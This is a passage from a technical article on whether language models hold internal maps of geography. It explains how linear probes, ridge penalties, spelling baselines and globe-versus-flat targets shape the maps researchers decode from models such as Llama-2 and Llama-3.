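# Maps inside language models: telling learned spatial structure from the analyst's choice of projection

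## Background: activations, probes and what "world model" means

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Its designers train it by adjusting its internal numbers to improve those predictions, and for most of the training it receives only text. Even so, researchers have drawn recognisable maps from the numbers such networks compute while making a prediction: flat maps of the Earth, a globe, a sphere of the night sky and, from a network trained on taxi routes, a street plan of Manhattan. These maps bear on a dispute about what a network can learn from text. Some people think it learns only which words go together, while others think it also learns something about the places and things the words describe. The second group often says that the network contains a "world model", but they don't all mean the same thing by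 the term.

### From a place name to a list of numbers

The networks discussed here are transformers, as are most current language models. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Place names tend to take several tokens. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) found that 97% of the names in a large collection of places and historical figures took more than one token in Pythia, a family of open research models. The median name took three.

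The network looks up a starting vector for each token, a list of several thousand numbers, and a stack of layers then revises these vectors. In each layer, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a second step transforms each token's vector separately. Both steps add their results to the vector instead of replacing it, and this running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

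A language model reads a name like "Addis Ababa" as several tokens. Before the first layer, the vector at the last token reflects only that token. Attention then brings in information from the earlier tokens, and later layers can add what the model learned to associate with the whole name during training. A researcher looking for a map therefore records the residual stream at the name's last token, at some layer partway through the model, and treats that vector as the model's activation for the place. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) did this for tens of thousands of place names in Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, and later studies have used the same method.

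An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Nobody can look at such a space, so every picture of a map inside a model depends on a rule for reducing thousands of numbers to two or three.

### Reading a coordinate with a linear probe

The most common rule is a linear probe, which has the form y = Wx + b. Here x is the activation and y is the coordinates to be predicted, such as latitude and longitude. W is a table of weights with one row per coordinate, and b holds one constant per coordinate. The researcher uses places with known coordinates to find the W and b that bring the predictions closest to the true values.

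Suppose, with invented numbers, that activations had only three entries, that the activation for Cairo was (1, 2, −0.5), and that the fitted weights for latitude were (12, 4, 8) with a constant of 14. The predicted latitude is 12×1 + 4×2 + 8×(−0.5) + 14 = 30, and Cairo does lie at about 30° north. A second set of weights for longitude, (−5, 15, −4) with a constant of 4, gives −5 + 30 + 2 + 4 = 31° east, which is also right. If the activations for Oslo and Kampala were (3, 0.5, −0.5) and (−1, 2, −0.5), the latitude weights would predict 48° and 6°, while the true values are about 60° and 0°.

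Researchers usually score a probe by R², the share of the variance in the target that the predictions explain. The three true latitudes have a mean of 30, and their squared deviations from it sum to 1,800. The probe's errors are 12, 0 and 6 degrees, and their squares sum to 180, so R² is 1 − 180/1,800 = 0.9. Guessing the mean every time would score 0, and anything worse would score below 0. The probe scores 0.9 even though its 12-degree error for Oslo is some 1,300 kilometres. Because the Earth is so large, a probe can explain most of the variance in latitude and still get the details badly wrong.

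A probe's score also means little if it is measured on the places used to fit the probe. A probe with more weights than places can generally match any target on those places, even random numbers. Researchers therefore hold out some places and report R² on those. This guards against simple memorisation but not against every shortcut, since a held-out Norwegian town still has many Norwegian neighbours in the training set.

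Keeping the formula linear has a similar purpose. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, point out that if the function reading the activations is very complex, we learn little about the network from its success, because the function may be computing the result itself.

### Principal components and static word embeddings

Principal component analysis needs no geographic coordinates. It finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variance, and so on. In the three invented activations, the first entry changes most and the last never changes. The first principal component runs roughly along (1, −0.4, 0) and accounts for about 97% of the variance. The cities fall along it from north to south, in the order Oslo, Cairo, Kampala.

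Real activations are seldom this simple. The largest differences between place names may be unrelated to position. Gurnee and Tegmark, for example, found that the first several components of their data separated types of entity. The method also does not fix which way a component points, so an analyst who wants north at the top may have to rotate or mirror the plot.

Static word embeddings, which are simpler than a transformer's activations, also yield maps. They assign each word one fixed vector, computed from statistics on which words occur near each other in a large body of text. "Georgia" has the same vector in a passage about Atlanta as in one about Tbilisi. If two words each make up a thousandth of a text and are unrelated, the pair should occur by chance at a rate of one in a million. If it actually occurs at a rate of four in a million, the ratio is 4, and the logarithm of that ratio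 is the pointwise mutual information of the two words. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe in effect compress a very large table of such co-occurrence statistics into a few hundred numbers per word. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) builds on a proof that the principal components of the resulting vectors are the dominant patterns of a closely related table.

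For a name of several words, a researcher can average the words' vectors. No network processes the name, so any map recovered from static embeddings can be obtained from fixed word associations alone.

### What the researcher supplies

A good deal of what a probe's map shows did not come from the model. The researcher fits the probe using the true coordinates of thousands of places. The map has two dimensions if the target has two numbers, and three if the researcher asks for x, y and z instead. In *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) obtained both an atlas and a globe this way from activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. He also drew grey lines on the atlas joining each predicted point to its true location, and enlarged the globe's predicted points by half so that readers could see them. These aids are sensible, but they make the continents easier to recognise.

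Gurnee and Tegmark describe how a probe could draw a good map from a model that has none. Suppose the three entries of an activation recorded only which country a place is in: (1, 0, 0) for anywhere in Norway, (0, 1, 0) for Egypt, (0, 0, 1) for Uganda. A probe with the weights (64, 27, 1) would put every place at roughly the middle latitude of its country. Extending this to every country and adding longitude would produce a passable atlas. But the information that Norway is north of Egypt would come from the probe's weights, which were fitted to coordinates the researcher supplied, and not from the activations.

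So a convincing map is compatible with very different contents. Four claims that writers often run together need separate evidence:

- *Decoding*: a formula fitted by a researcher can read the position of a place from its activation.
- *Distance*: the activations themselves lie close together for neighbouring places and far apart for remote ones, before any probe has stretched or rotated them.
- *Use*: the rest of the network's computation depends on this structure, so that altering it alters the output in a predictable way.
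- *New cases*: the structure supports correct answers to questions whose answers the training text did not spell out.

The decoding claim holds for the country code, but the distance claim does not. The code's three points are all equally far apart (√2), so Norway is no further from Uganda than from Egypt. In the earlier invented activations, Oslo is 2.5 units from Cairo and 4.3 from Kampala, and Cairo is 2 from Kampala. These distances are roughly proportional to the real ones.

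Distances between a network's activations can match distances in the world without affecting what the network does. Li and colleagues imagine an internal layer with two parts, one of which holds a faithful model of the world while the later layers read only the other. A probe would easily find the model, but the model would explain none of the network's behaviour. Because a probe score can't show whether a network uses what the probe finds, researchers usually look for evidence of use by changing the activations and observing the output. Li and colleagues give the example of a network trained on Amazon reviews in which one neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When researchers held that neuron at 0 during text generation, the network wrote negative continuations, and when they held it at 1, it wrote positive ones.

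Correct answers are also imperfect evidence of a world model, because a system can store them one by one. Li and colleagues mention a program that looks up the next tic-tac-toe board state in a table of move sequences. Its accuracy is perfect, but it would be odd to say that it has a model of the game.

Conversely, a model can store places well enough but combine them badly. In the discussion under Chris_Leong (2023), *What evidence is there of LLM's containing world models?*, the commenter Radford Neal reported asking ChatGPT, which was running GPT-4, about the most direct flight from Ecuador to Sri Lanka. ChatGPT said the plane would cross the Atlantic and then Brazil, in the wrong order. The model could have made this mistake even if its activations encoded Ecuador's longitude accurately.

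### Definitions of a world model

Definitions of "world model" range from little more than decodable information about the world to a working simulation of it. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, a world model usually covers both the state of an environment and what each action would do to it. Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul define world models as "structure-preserving, behaviorally efficacious representations" of real entities, relations and processes, so a representation must affect behavior to count. Gurnee and Tegmark say that the representations of space and time they found do not amount to a dynamic causal world model, though such a model would need them.

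Li and colleagues give the most exact version, and they deliberately leave out actions. Their definition splits the network in two. Let W be the world and let α be the process of observation that turns it into input data X, here text. The early layers f₁ turn X into activations Z, and the later layers f₂ turn Z into outputs Y. Let M be a simplified picture of the world, such as the latitudes and longitudes of places, and let φ₁ be the function that assigns to the world its simplified picture. The network contains the world model M if some function g, from a class fixed in advance as simple, satisfies

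g(f₁(α(w))) = φ₁(w)

for each state w of the world, at least to a good approximation. In words, reading the activation gives the same result as consulting an atlas. When the simple functions are the linear ones, g is a linear probe.

Taken alone, this formally states the decoding claim, and Li and colleagues add conditions because it is too easy to satisfy. They call a world model *learned* only if no comparably simple function reads M straight from the input X. They call it *emergent* only if M cannot be read simply from the output either, which excludes networks whose task was to report M. It is *causal* if M predicts some varying aspect of the output, as the sentiment neuron predicted the tone of the review, and *causally complete* if M determines the output entirely. They doubt that anyone will find a complete world model inside ChatGPT, and they expect general-purpose systems to have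 at most *local* ones, which operate for only some inputs.

They are cautious about the Llama-2 maps. Co-occurrence statistics already contain a rough linear model of geography, so they think more work is needed before anyone can call the maps learned in their sense. How strong this objection is depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the name "Oslo", the network had to acquire the city's latitude, because the letters don't contain it. But a table of co-occurrences over the whole training text contains something close to the latitude, so if that table is the input, the network only had to keep information that was already there.

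### Structural correspondence and exploitation

Philosophers of mind arrived at comparable conditions while asking what makes a brain state represent anything. One family of theories starts from structural correspondence, which pairs internal states with things in the world so that two states stand in a given relation exactly when the things they are paired with stand in a matching relation. The standard example comes from the rat hippocampus, where place cells fire when the animal is at particular locations. Cells for adjacent locations tend to excite one another, so joint activity among the cells corresponds to nearness among the places. The two relations need not be of the same kind, so cells for neighbouring places need not be next to each other in the brain.

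Correspondence alone is too weak a test of representation, because with enough freedom in choosing the relations, almost anything corresponds to almost anything else. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, therefore follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in requiring that the system *exploit* the correspondence. Williams divides this requirement into two questions.

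One question is whether later processing responds to the internal relation (causal sensitivity). A person's neurons differ slightly in colour, and one could surely pair them with objects in the surroundings so that their shades mirrored some relation between those objects. But nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's colour. The other question is whether the system does well at its tasks because its internal structure matches this part of the world (success relevance). Distances between states of a frog's brain might by chance match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that match would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

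Any successful probe produces a correspondence of a sort, because places line up in the right order along the direction it finds. The country code also passes this test, with weights of 64, 27 and 1, so such a correspondence is easy to produce. Whether the network exploits it depends on whether the network itself responds to order along that direction, which the researcher's choice of weights cannot establish.

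Language models raise a difficulty that rats do not, because the statistics of text correspond to geography. A network whose activations correspond to those statistics will therefore correspond to geography too. The match with the text could explain the model's success, and the match with the world could be a side effect. To ask what would count as success, Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears of it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" would be wrong about the capital but right about what people write.

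He argues that which description fits depends on what training rewarded. Pre-training, the long first stage, rewards likely continuations whether or not they are true. Later training on human ratings can reward answers for being correct. He concludes that it is a live empirical possibility that text-only models represent the real world, but he does not claim that they do.

### Where the main authors stand

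Gurnee and Tegmark ask whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or more coherent representations that reflect the real world, and they report evidence for the latter. They argue that the models they studied have the "basic ingredients of a world model". They conjecture that these ingredients are part of a fuller causal model that the network uses for inference, but acknowledge that they do not show this.

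Barenholtz answers that probes can decode much of the same information from static embeddings, so successful decoding does not show whether a model has a map or a rich set of word associations. He does not claim that language models lack world models, but he thinks anyone who reports a decoding result should run the same probe on static embeddings of the same items. They should then report how large the network's advantage is, and whether the network encodes a different kind of structure or only a finer-grained version of the same one.

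Karkada and colleagues study where the geometry comes from. They assume that how often two places appear together, relative to chance, depends only on the distance between them and not on where the pair lies on the map, a property they call translation symmetry. From this they derive the shape that word vectors must take. They prove this for word embeddings, and their measurements suggest that the same shapes persist in large language models. Their result gives a mechanism for how Barenholtz's word associations produce the geometry. They describe such models as developing a form of perceptual grounding, rather than debunking the idea, even though the models learn from text alone.

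In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) propose dropping the question of whether a model has a world model. "A model is something a system *has*; modeling is something it *does*", they write, and a system may do it in several ways at once and with uneven success. Representing the layout of an environment, keeping track of one's position in it and choosing a move towards a goal are separate capacities. Their taxi model represented the street map faithfully but still produced some wrong routes. Their probes could read latitude and longitude from that model's activations, but they state that they have not shown that the model uses this information.

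One reply to the word-association argument accepts its facts. Text reflects geography because people write about real places, so a network that compresses the statistics of text well enough may end up with a model of what produced them. The commenter whestler argued this under jacob_drori's post, adding that such a model could supply distances between places that no text mentions together. Another commenter there, gwern, observed that the word2vec results can be taken to show either that language models are doing nothing special, since such a simple method does the same, or that even the simple method has learned something about the world.

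In the 2023 thread, jacob_cannell compared two ways a network could answer questions such as which country lies south of Chad. It could memorise each answer, or it could store approximate coordinates for each country and treat "south of" as a shift in that space. The second method answers all such questions with far fewer parameters. ChristianKl replied that this favours the development of world models in language models, but "doesn't prove that an individual LLM uses a world model" to answer any given question.

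## Fitting the probe: how a world map was drawn from Llama-2

Most attempts to read maps out of language models follow a method that Gurnee and Tegmark published in 2023. They took the question of whether these models contain a world model "as literally as possible" and tried to extract an actual map. They had to make choices at each step, from selecting the places to plotting the predictions, and several of those choices affect how good the map looks.

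### Names in, activations out

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six datasets. Three contain places: 39,585 from around the world, 29,997 from the United States, and 19,838 from New York City, where the entries include schools, churches and bridges. The other three contain 37,539 historical figures, 31,321 songs, films and books, and 28,389 newspaper headlines. These have dates instead of coordinates, to test whether the same method can recover a timeline.

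The world places came from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. Gurnee and Tegmark dropped any place whose article had fewer than 5,000 views over three years, since the model had probably learned little about it. They also removed duplicate names of American cities and counties (there are 31 Washington Counties) unless one place had at least twice the population of the next. About a quarter of the world names ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". They rewrote these as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not read its activation at the word "Iowa". But "Iowa" still comes earlier in the name, and attention can carry information about it to the last token, where the probe reads.

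They then fed each name, preceded only by a start-of-text marker, to the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama-2. They recorded the last token's activation at every layer. Each activation consists of 4,096 numbers in the smallest model and 8,192 in the largest.

### Ridge regression and the pull towards the centre

Put the activations from one layer into a table A, with one row per place, and the true latitudes and longitudes into a table Y. Ridge regression chooses the weights W that minimise

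‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

and the solution is Ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY, where I is the identity matrix. The first term is the sum of squared errors. The second is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its size. With thousands of weights available, a formula without the penalty can use tiny accidental differences between activations to fit individual training places, and it usually needs large weights to do so. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each training place from a fit to all the others and keeps the λ that does best.

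The penalty also pulls predictions towards the average location of the training places. In the previous section's invented three-city example, we can predict latitude from the first entry of the activation alone. Oslo, Cairo and Kampala have entries of 3, 1 and −1, which differ from their mean by 2, 0 and −2. Their latitudes differ from the mean of 30° by 30, 0 and −30. Ordinary least squares gives a weight of 120/8 = 15 degrees per unit and predicts all three latitudes correctly. With λ = 2 the weight is 120/(8 + 2) = 12, so the predicted latitude falls to 54° for Oslo, rises to 6° for Kampala and stays at 30° for Cairo.

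The pull is weaker in directions along which the activations vary more. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, writes the ridge solution in a form that shows this. If the squared spread of the activations along some direction adds up to d², the penalty multiplies that direction's contribution by d²/(d² + λ). In the example, the factor is 8/10. Under the same penalty, a direction with a squared spread of 0.5 would keep only a fifth of its contribution. So if the activations separate Norway from Egypt along a direction of large variance and Oslo from Bergen along one of small variance, the penalty mostly removes the distinction between Oslo and Bergen.

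Predictions would bunch towards the middle even without a penalty, because the activations don't determine position exactly. When an activation is consistent with several locations, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is their average. In a least-squares fit, the predictions lie, on average, only a fraction R² of the way from the mean to the true position. With an R² of 0.88, towns 50° from the mean are placed on average about 44° from it. With an R² of 0.22, buildings 10 kilometres from the centre of a city map are placed on average about 2.2 kilometres from it.

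Gurnee and Tegmark's best-known picture uses layer 50 of the 70-billion-parameter model. It includes only places from the test set and colours each one by its true continent. The colours make it easy to see that the continents are separated, but it is harder to tell how far any one town is from its true location. The table lists the choices behind such a picture.

| Choice | What Gurnee and Tegmark did | How it can improve the map | How it can spoil the map |
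|---|---|---|---|
| Items dropped | Removed obscure places and many duplicates | Takes out names that no probe could place | Leaves an uneven sample; Britain has far more railway stations in it than any other country |
| Prompt | Used the name alone for the main results | A region's name in the text gives away the rough position | Unrelated text before the name adds noise |
| Token | Read the last token of the name | Attention has had the chance to bring in the whole name | At early layers the vector reflects only a fragment |
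| Layer | Probed all layers, compared models at 60% depth | Choosing the best layer on the test places inflates the score | A layer too early or too late may hold less about location |
| Penalty | Set λ by cross-validation | Stops the probe from fitting accidents | Too large a λ squeezes the map into its centre |
| Split | Held out individual places; kept buildings of one New York complex together | Near neighbours in the training set make test places easy | Holding out a whole region forces the probe to extrapolate |
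| Plotting scale | Projected test places onto the fitted latitude and longitude | Axes stretched to fit the predictions hide the bunching | True axes make a shrunken map look cramped |

### The scores, and what spelling alone achieves

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, provides a baseline for this study's R² scores by predicting the same targets without a language model, from counts of the two- to four-character sequences in each name's spelling. The table compares Garg's scores with those of Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes, all on held-out items.

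| Dataset | Spelling alone | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York places | 0.33 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films, books | 0.16 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Spelling predicts location surprisingly well because names carry regional endings, and some contain the name of a state. Even so, the probes for world and US places explain between 63% and 77% of the variance that spelling leaves unexplained. The New York result is much weaker. Garg refitted the 7B probe and got 0.218, almost exactly the published figure, so the low score is not an error in the original analysis. Spelling scores higher than the 7B probe, and the 70B score falls within the confidence interval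 for spelling (0.29 to 0.37). Because the 70B model did better than the 7B, Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that large enough models could form detailed maps of individual cities. Garg points out that larger models may simply make better use of borough names and street numbers.

The scores rise smoothly through the first half of the network's layers and then level off. Gurnee and Tegmark started at layer 1, after the model had begun processing the name. Barenholtz added layer 0, where the vector encodes only the last fragment of the name. In Llama-2-7B, that fragment alone gives an R² of 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude, compared with 0.88 for both at layer 24. More than half of the final score is therefore available before any attention takes place, and the layers add the rest.

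Size and training data matter too. The Pythia models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, scored well below Llama-2, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because they were trained on less text (300 billion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for Llama-2). The Llama-2 map is still coarse. Barenholtz found a median error of 758 kilometres for about 6,000 test places with the 7B model. Within a country, predicted and true positions correlate at only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude.

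### Checks on the probe

Gurnee and Tegmark replaced the linear probe with a small neural network of 256 neurons to test whether the linear one missed any information. The nonlinear probe raised R² by 0.015 to 0.02 for world places, but did slightly worse for New York at every model size. Llama-2 is therefore unlikely to hold much more geographic information that only a nonlinear probe can recover. This doesn't show that the model stores latitude as a quantity, because a linear probe can also recover coordinates from a code for the country.

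The result may not carry over to other models. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) compared linear and nonlinear probes on models trained on descriptions of how places lie relative to one another. In one case the nonlinear probe reached an R² of 0.99 and the linear probe 0.68, but in another the linear probe reached at least 0.97. The paper's linear probe was a plain regression without a ridge penalty, so overfitting could explain part of the gap.

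A linear probe on Llama-2 has at least 4,096 weights per coordinate, so it could also be memorising locations. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark refitted their probes on only the largest principal components of the activations, which cut the number of weights by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The predictions were in accurate rank order with few components, but a high R² required many more. They infer that position is among the larger sources of variation between names, and that the probe needs its remaining weights to convert the model's layout into degrees. Barenholtz kept 300 components of the 7B model's activations and lost almost no accuracy, with an R² of 0.86 for latitude and 0.87 for longitude. The map therefore does not depend on the full set of weights. However, the leading components could equally reflect differences between countries instead of a continuous map.

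To separate those two possibilities, Gurnee and Tegmark held out one country at a time from the probe's training data and checked where the probe placed it. They measured proximity error, the share of places predicted to be closer to a town's true location than the town itself was, for which chance is 0.5. For the 7B model, the error averaged 0.071 when the training set included other places from the same country and 0.170 when it did not. The probe put the held-out countries in roughly the right direction but at the wrong absolute position.

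A probe that relied only on unrelated country labels should fail this test, because it would have no learned weight for the held-out country's label. The test therefore counts against the simplest version of the country-code explanation. Gurnee and Tegmark call it weak evidence, since a probe using a hierarchy of labels could pass. If the model had a feature for Scandinavia, a probe fitted without Norway could still place Norway near Sweden. For New York, the errors with a borough held out ranged from 0.433 to 0.473, only slightly better than chance.

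Barenholtz made the test harder by holding out whole continents. Every set of activations then gave a negative R², which is worse than guessing the average location of the held-out places every time. A probe that ignored the activations and always guessed the average of its training places would also score below zero, because that average excludes the held-out continent. The result shows that a linear probe fitted to four continents cannot extend its map to a fifth, but the activations could still contain a layout.

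A latitude probe could also be adding up separate directions, such as one for cities and another for lakes. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole types of place from the probe's training data. In the 70B model, the proximity error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, so different types of place largely share the same directions.

Finally, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe. Some of these track location on their own, for all the types of place in the data. No one trained them on coordinates, so the probe's supervision cannot have created them. But they found them by searching for matches to a supervised direction, which favours neurons whose activity rises or falls steadily across the map. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, had the same problem with neurons that respond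 to numbers. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with the number, they found only ones that rise or fall steadily. They found neurons with a preferred number in every model once they used a criterion that allowed other response shapes. By analogy, a search guided by a latitude probe could easily miss a neuron that responds to one region. Editing experiments are needed to test whether the model depends on any of these neurons.

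### Prompts and tokens

At least in Llama-2, the map is fairly stable under sensible changes of wording, although Gurnee and Tegmark expected that the text around a place name might help or hinder the model's recall of its location. Asking for the latitude and longitude made almost no difference to the probe's score, and neither did a hint that the place was in the United States or New York. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the score considerably, and writing the name in capitals lowered it somewhat.

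Decoupes and Guille (2026) got a different answer in *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*. They fitted ridge probes to 100 of the 1,000 most populous French towns and tested them on the other 900, using models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The probes consistently predicted coordinates more accurately from a question about the town than from its name alone. Questions asking for the coordinates, especially in French, worked best overall, with some exceptions. The choice of layer may explain the disagreement. Decoupes and Guille probed the last layer, whose output the model converts directly into a prediction of the next token, and a question about coordinates makes location relevant to that prediction. Ambiguity probably matters as well, since "Nice" or "Tours" on its own may not refer to a town.

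In *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025) resolved ambiguous place names by adding the region to every prompt, for example the province after an Italian town. They averaged the activations of Mistral-7B-Instruct over all the tokens instead of taking the last. They used Moran's I, a standard measure of spatial autocorrelation, instead of a probe to test whether individual activation values are more alike in neighbouring places than in distant ones. Because this method fits no weights, the analyst cannot supply the geography through them. However, the prompts for two towns in the same province share the province's name, and the average includes its tokens. De Sabbata and colleagues expected some similarity for this reason, so similarity within a province is weak evidence that the model has learned where the towns are.

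### Compressed, tuned and newer models

Many researchers can run large models only after quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. Decoupes and Guille found that cutting 16 bits to 4 made the decoded coordinates less accurate in every case. At 16 bits, larger models generally gave more accurate maps, up to 32 billion parameters. The 70- and 72-billion-parameter models, which they could run only at 4 bits, did no better than 7- or 14-billion-parameter models at 16 bits, and sometimes did worse. Comparing model sizes without accounting for the number of bits could therefore hide an improvement due to size.

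Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, made the coordinates harder to decode in the Llama models. It made little difference in Mistral and Qwen, apart from one early Mistral version. Decoupes and Guille suggest that tuning the Llama models may keep the geographic information but disturb its linear layout, or may displace some of the information. They leave it to future work to try a nonlinear probe, which could help distinguish the two explanations.

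A probe can avoid some of the errors in a model's written answers. When Decoupes and Guille asked directly for coordinates, some Mistral and Llama models omitted the minus sign from western longitudes, which placed towns in Brittany east of the Greenwich meridian.

Wu and colleagues looked for the map in 17 models from five families, some of them instruction-tuned, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, and found it in all of them. R² ranged from 0.43 to 0.68 and fell to nearly zero when they shuffled the coordinates among the cities. R² did not visibly rise with model size. The smallest model scored 0.53 for latitude and 0.67 for longitude, and the largest scored 0.58 and 0.45. But they used only 45 cities and trained each probe on about 36, which is too few to detect a modest trend. They also ran the models with 24 billion or more parameters at 4 or 8 bits. In a check on a 32-billion-parameter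 model, 8-bit storage barely changed their results on steering and number neurons, but the losses that Decoupes and Guille describe occurred at 4 bits.

Wu and colleagues attribute the map's consistency to the fact that it comes from decoding alone, with no choice of neurons or intervention strength to distort it. This slightly overstates the advantage of decoding, since they also chose the probe's layer and penalty, based on held-out performance. Still, their result shows that a coarse linear map is not unique to Llama-2.

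A language model may need targeted training to learn a city in detail. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tuned Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and gpt-oss-20b to describe locations in Los Angeles or London, using text from Airbnb listings. Before tuning, two of the models wrote descriptions that were less accurate than ones drawn at random from the training set, and the third did only slightly better. A nonlinear probe applied to each layer had lower error on the tuned models than on the untuned ones. The probe differs from Gurnee and Tegmark's, so the scores are not comparable, but the improvement suggests that a weak city map reflects the model's training data rather than a fixed limit of its architecture.

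### Features that are easier to read than latitude

All of these probes use latitude and longitude as fixed targets. Modell returned to the US places and Llama-2-7B, but searched through smooth functions of position for the ones that a linear probe can predict best. The best function had a higher R² on test places than either latitude or longitude. Modell then mixed the top 32 functions to produce new ones that would each be close to zero over most of the map, and many of these picked out individual states. The mixing rule favours compact patches, so the analyst's choice of rule partly determined their shape. But the rule could not have isolated a state if the 32 functions had not contained enough information to do so.

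Latitude is therefore one of many functions of position that a linear probe can read from this model, and not the one it reads best. Gurnee and Tegmark conjectured something similar in 2023, that the model uses a mesh of reference points at several scales and represents each place as a mixture of the nearest ones. A probe could read latitude and longitude from such a mesh even if neither were one of its axes.

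## Choosing the target: flat map or globe

The atlas and the globe that jacob_drori drew from Llama-3 used the same model and differed only in what the probe was trained to predict. A flat map and a globe arrange some parts of the world very differently, so the model's own arrangement can hardly match both exactly. A good fit to one target must therefore be weaker evidence of that arrangement than the picture suggests.

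### A globe from Llama-3

Write φ for latitude and λ for longitude, and let the Earth's radius be 1. The position of a place in space is then

x = cos φ cos λ, y = cos φ sin λ, z = sin φ.

The x axis runs from the centre of the Earth to the equator at 0° longitude, off West Africa. The y axis runs to the equator at 90° east, in the Indian Ocean, and the z axis to the North Pole. Cairo, at 30° north and 31° east, has the coordinates (0.74, 0.45, 0.50).

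A globe is sometimes more useful than an atlas, for instance when thinking about distances, and jacob_drori wanted to know whether language models use one. He took Gurnee and Tegmark's list of about 40,000 landmarks, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct which country each was in, and removed the roughly 7,000 it failed on. He fed in the remaining names with no text before them, recorded the last token's activation 70% of the way through the model, and fitted a linear probe to predict each place's x, y and z coordinates. On the fifth of the places he kept for testing, roughly 6,600, the mean straight-line distance through the Earth between the predicted and true positions was 535 miles, about as far as from Paris to Berlin. A probe that put every place at the centre of the Earth would miss by 3,959 miles.

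The activations came from the model, but the analyst chose nearly everything else, including the filter, the depth of 70% and, above all, the target. The filter removed places whose country the model could not identify, which a probe would presumably have placed badly. That is reasonable for studying the shape of the model's knowledge, but it means the 535-mile figure describes only places whose country the model could identify.

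The picture was round only partly because of the target. Every training place lay on a sphere, but a linear probe has three separate outputs, so its predictions for new places need not lie at a distance of 1 from the centre. If the activations lacked the necessary information, the predicted points would fall inside the sphere. This is hard to judge by eye because the plot shows the predicted points at 1.5 times their actual distance from the centre. A histogram of the actual distances would have shown how closely the points fit a sphere.

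He concluded that language models contain "a pretty good linear representation" of a globe, after saying the same of the atlas. But he had asked whether models use a globe, and a successful probe can't establish whether they do.

### What one layout predicts about the other

Suppose a model's activations contained only x, y and z (a pure globe code), and a researcher fitted a probe for latitude and longitude. For places spread evenly over the sphere, we can calculate exactly how well the probe would do.

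If places are spread evenly over the globe, the sine of latitude is uniform between −1 and 1, so the polar caps hold few places. The coordinates x, y and z are uncorrelated, and each has a variance of 1/3. When predictors are uncorrelated, R² is the sum of their squared correlations with the target.

Take longitude first, in radians from −π to π. Swapping east and west reverses the sign of λ and of y but leaves x and z alone, so only y can help. The covariance of λ with y is the average of cos φ, which is π/4, times the average of λ sin λ, which is 1. The variance of λ is π²/3. Hence

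R² = (π/4)² / (1/3 × π²/3) = 9/16 ≈ 0.56.

For latitude only z helps, by the same argument with north and south. The covariance of φ with sin φ is π/8, and the variance of φ is π²/4 − 2, so

R² = (π/8)² / (1/3 × (π²/4 − 2)) ≈ 0.99.

If the activations instead contain only latitude and longitude (a flat code), they predict z with a squared correlation of 0.99 and y with 9/16, because squared correlations are the same in both directions. They cannot predict x at all. Longitude has no linear relation to x because cos λ is the same at equal distances east and west of Greenwich, and latitude has none because cos λ averages to zero around every parallel.

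| Activations contain only | Probe target | R² for evenly spread places |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | latitude | 0.99 |
| x, y, z | longitude | 9/16 |
| latitude, longitude | z, towards the North Pole | 0.99 |
| latitude, longitude | y, towards 90° east | 9/16 |
| latitude, longitude | x, towards 0° longitude | 0 |

A researcher who tested a pure globe code against only the flat target, and averaged R² over the two coordinates, would get 0.78 and could mistake the code for a flat map. The reverse mistake is harder to make because a flat code averages only 0.52 on the globe's three axes.

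The errors also follow a pattern, with the probe placing locations near the 180° meridian close to 0°. The best linear prediction of longitude from a globe code is 135° × y. It puts Anadyr, in the far east of Russia, at 2° east instead of 178° east, and Nome, in Alaska, at 15° west instead of 165° west. The errors are smaller for Tokyo, which it puts at 71° east instead of 140°, and Singapore, which it puts at 131° east instead of 104°.

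A flat code fitted to a globe fails differently, because its predictions all lie on a flat sheet through the Earth's centre, with x equal to zero everywhere. Anadyr and Nome, which are about 800 kilometres apart, come out at opposite edges of the sheet, about 9,100 kilometres from each other. The root-mean-square error over all places would be about 2,750 miles. Compared with that, a mean error of 535 miles looks like strong evidence that Llama-3's activations contain more than a flat code.

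### Landmarks are not evenly spread

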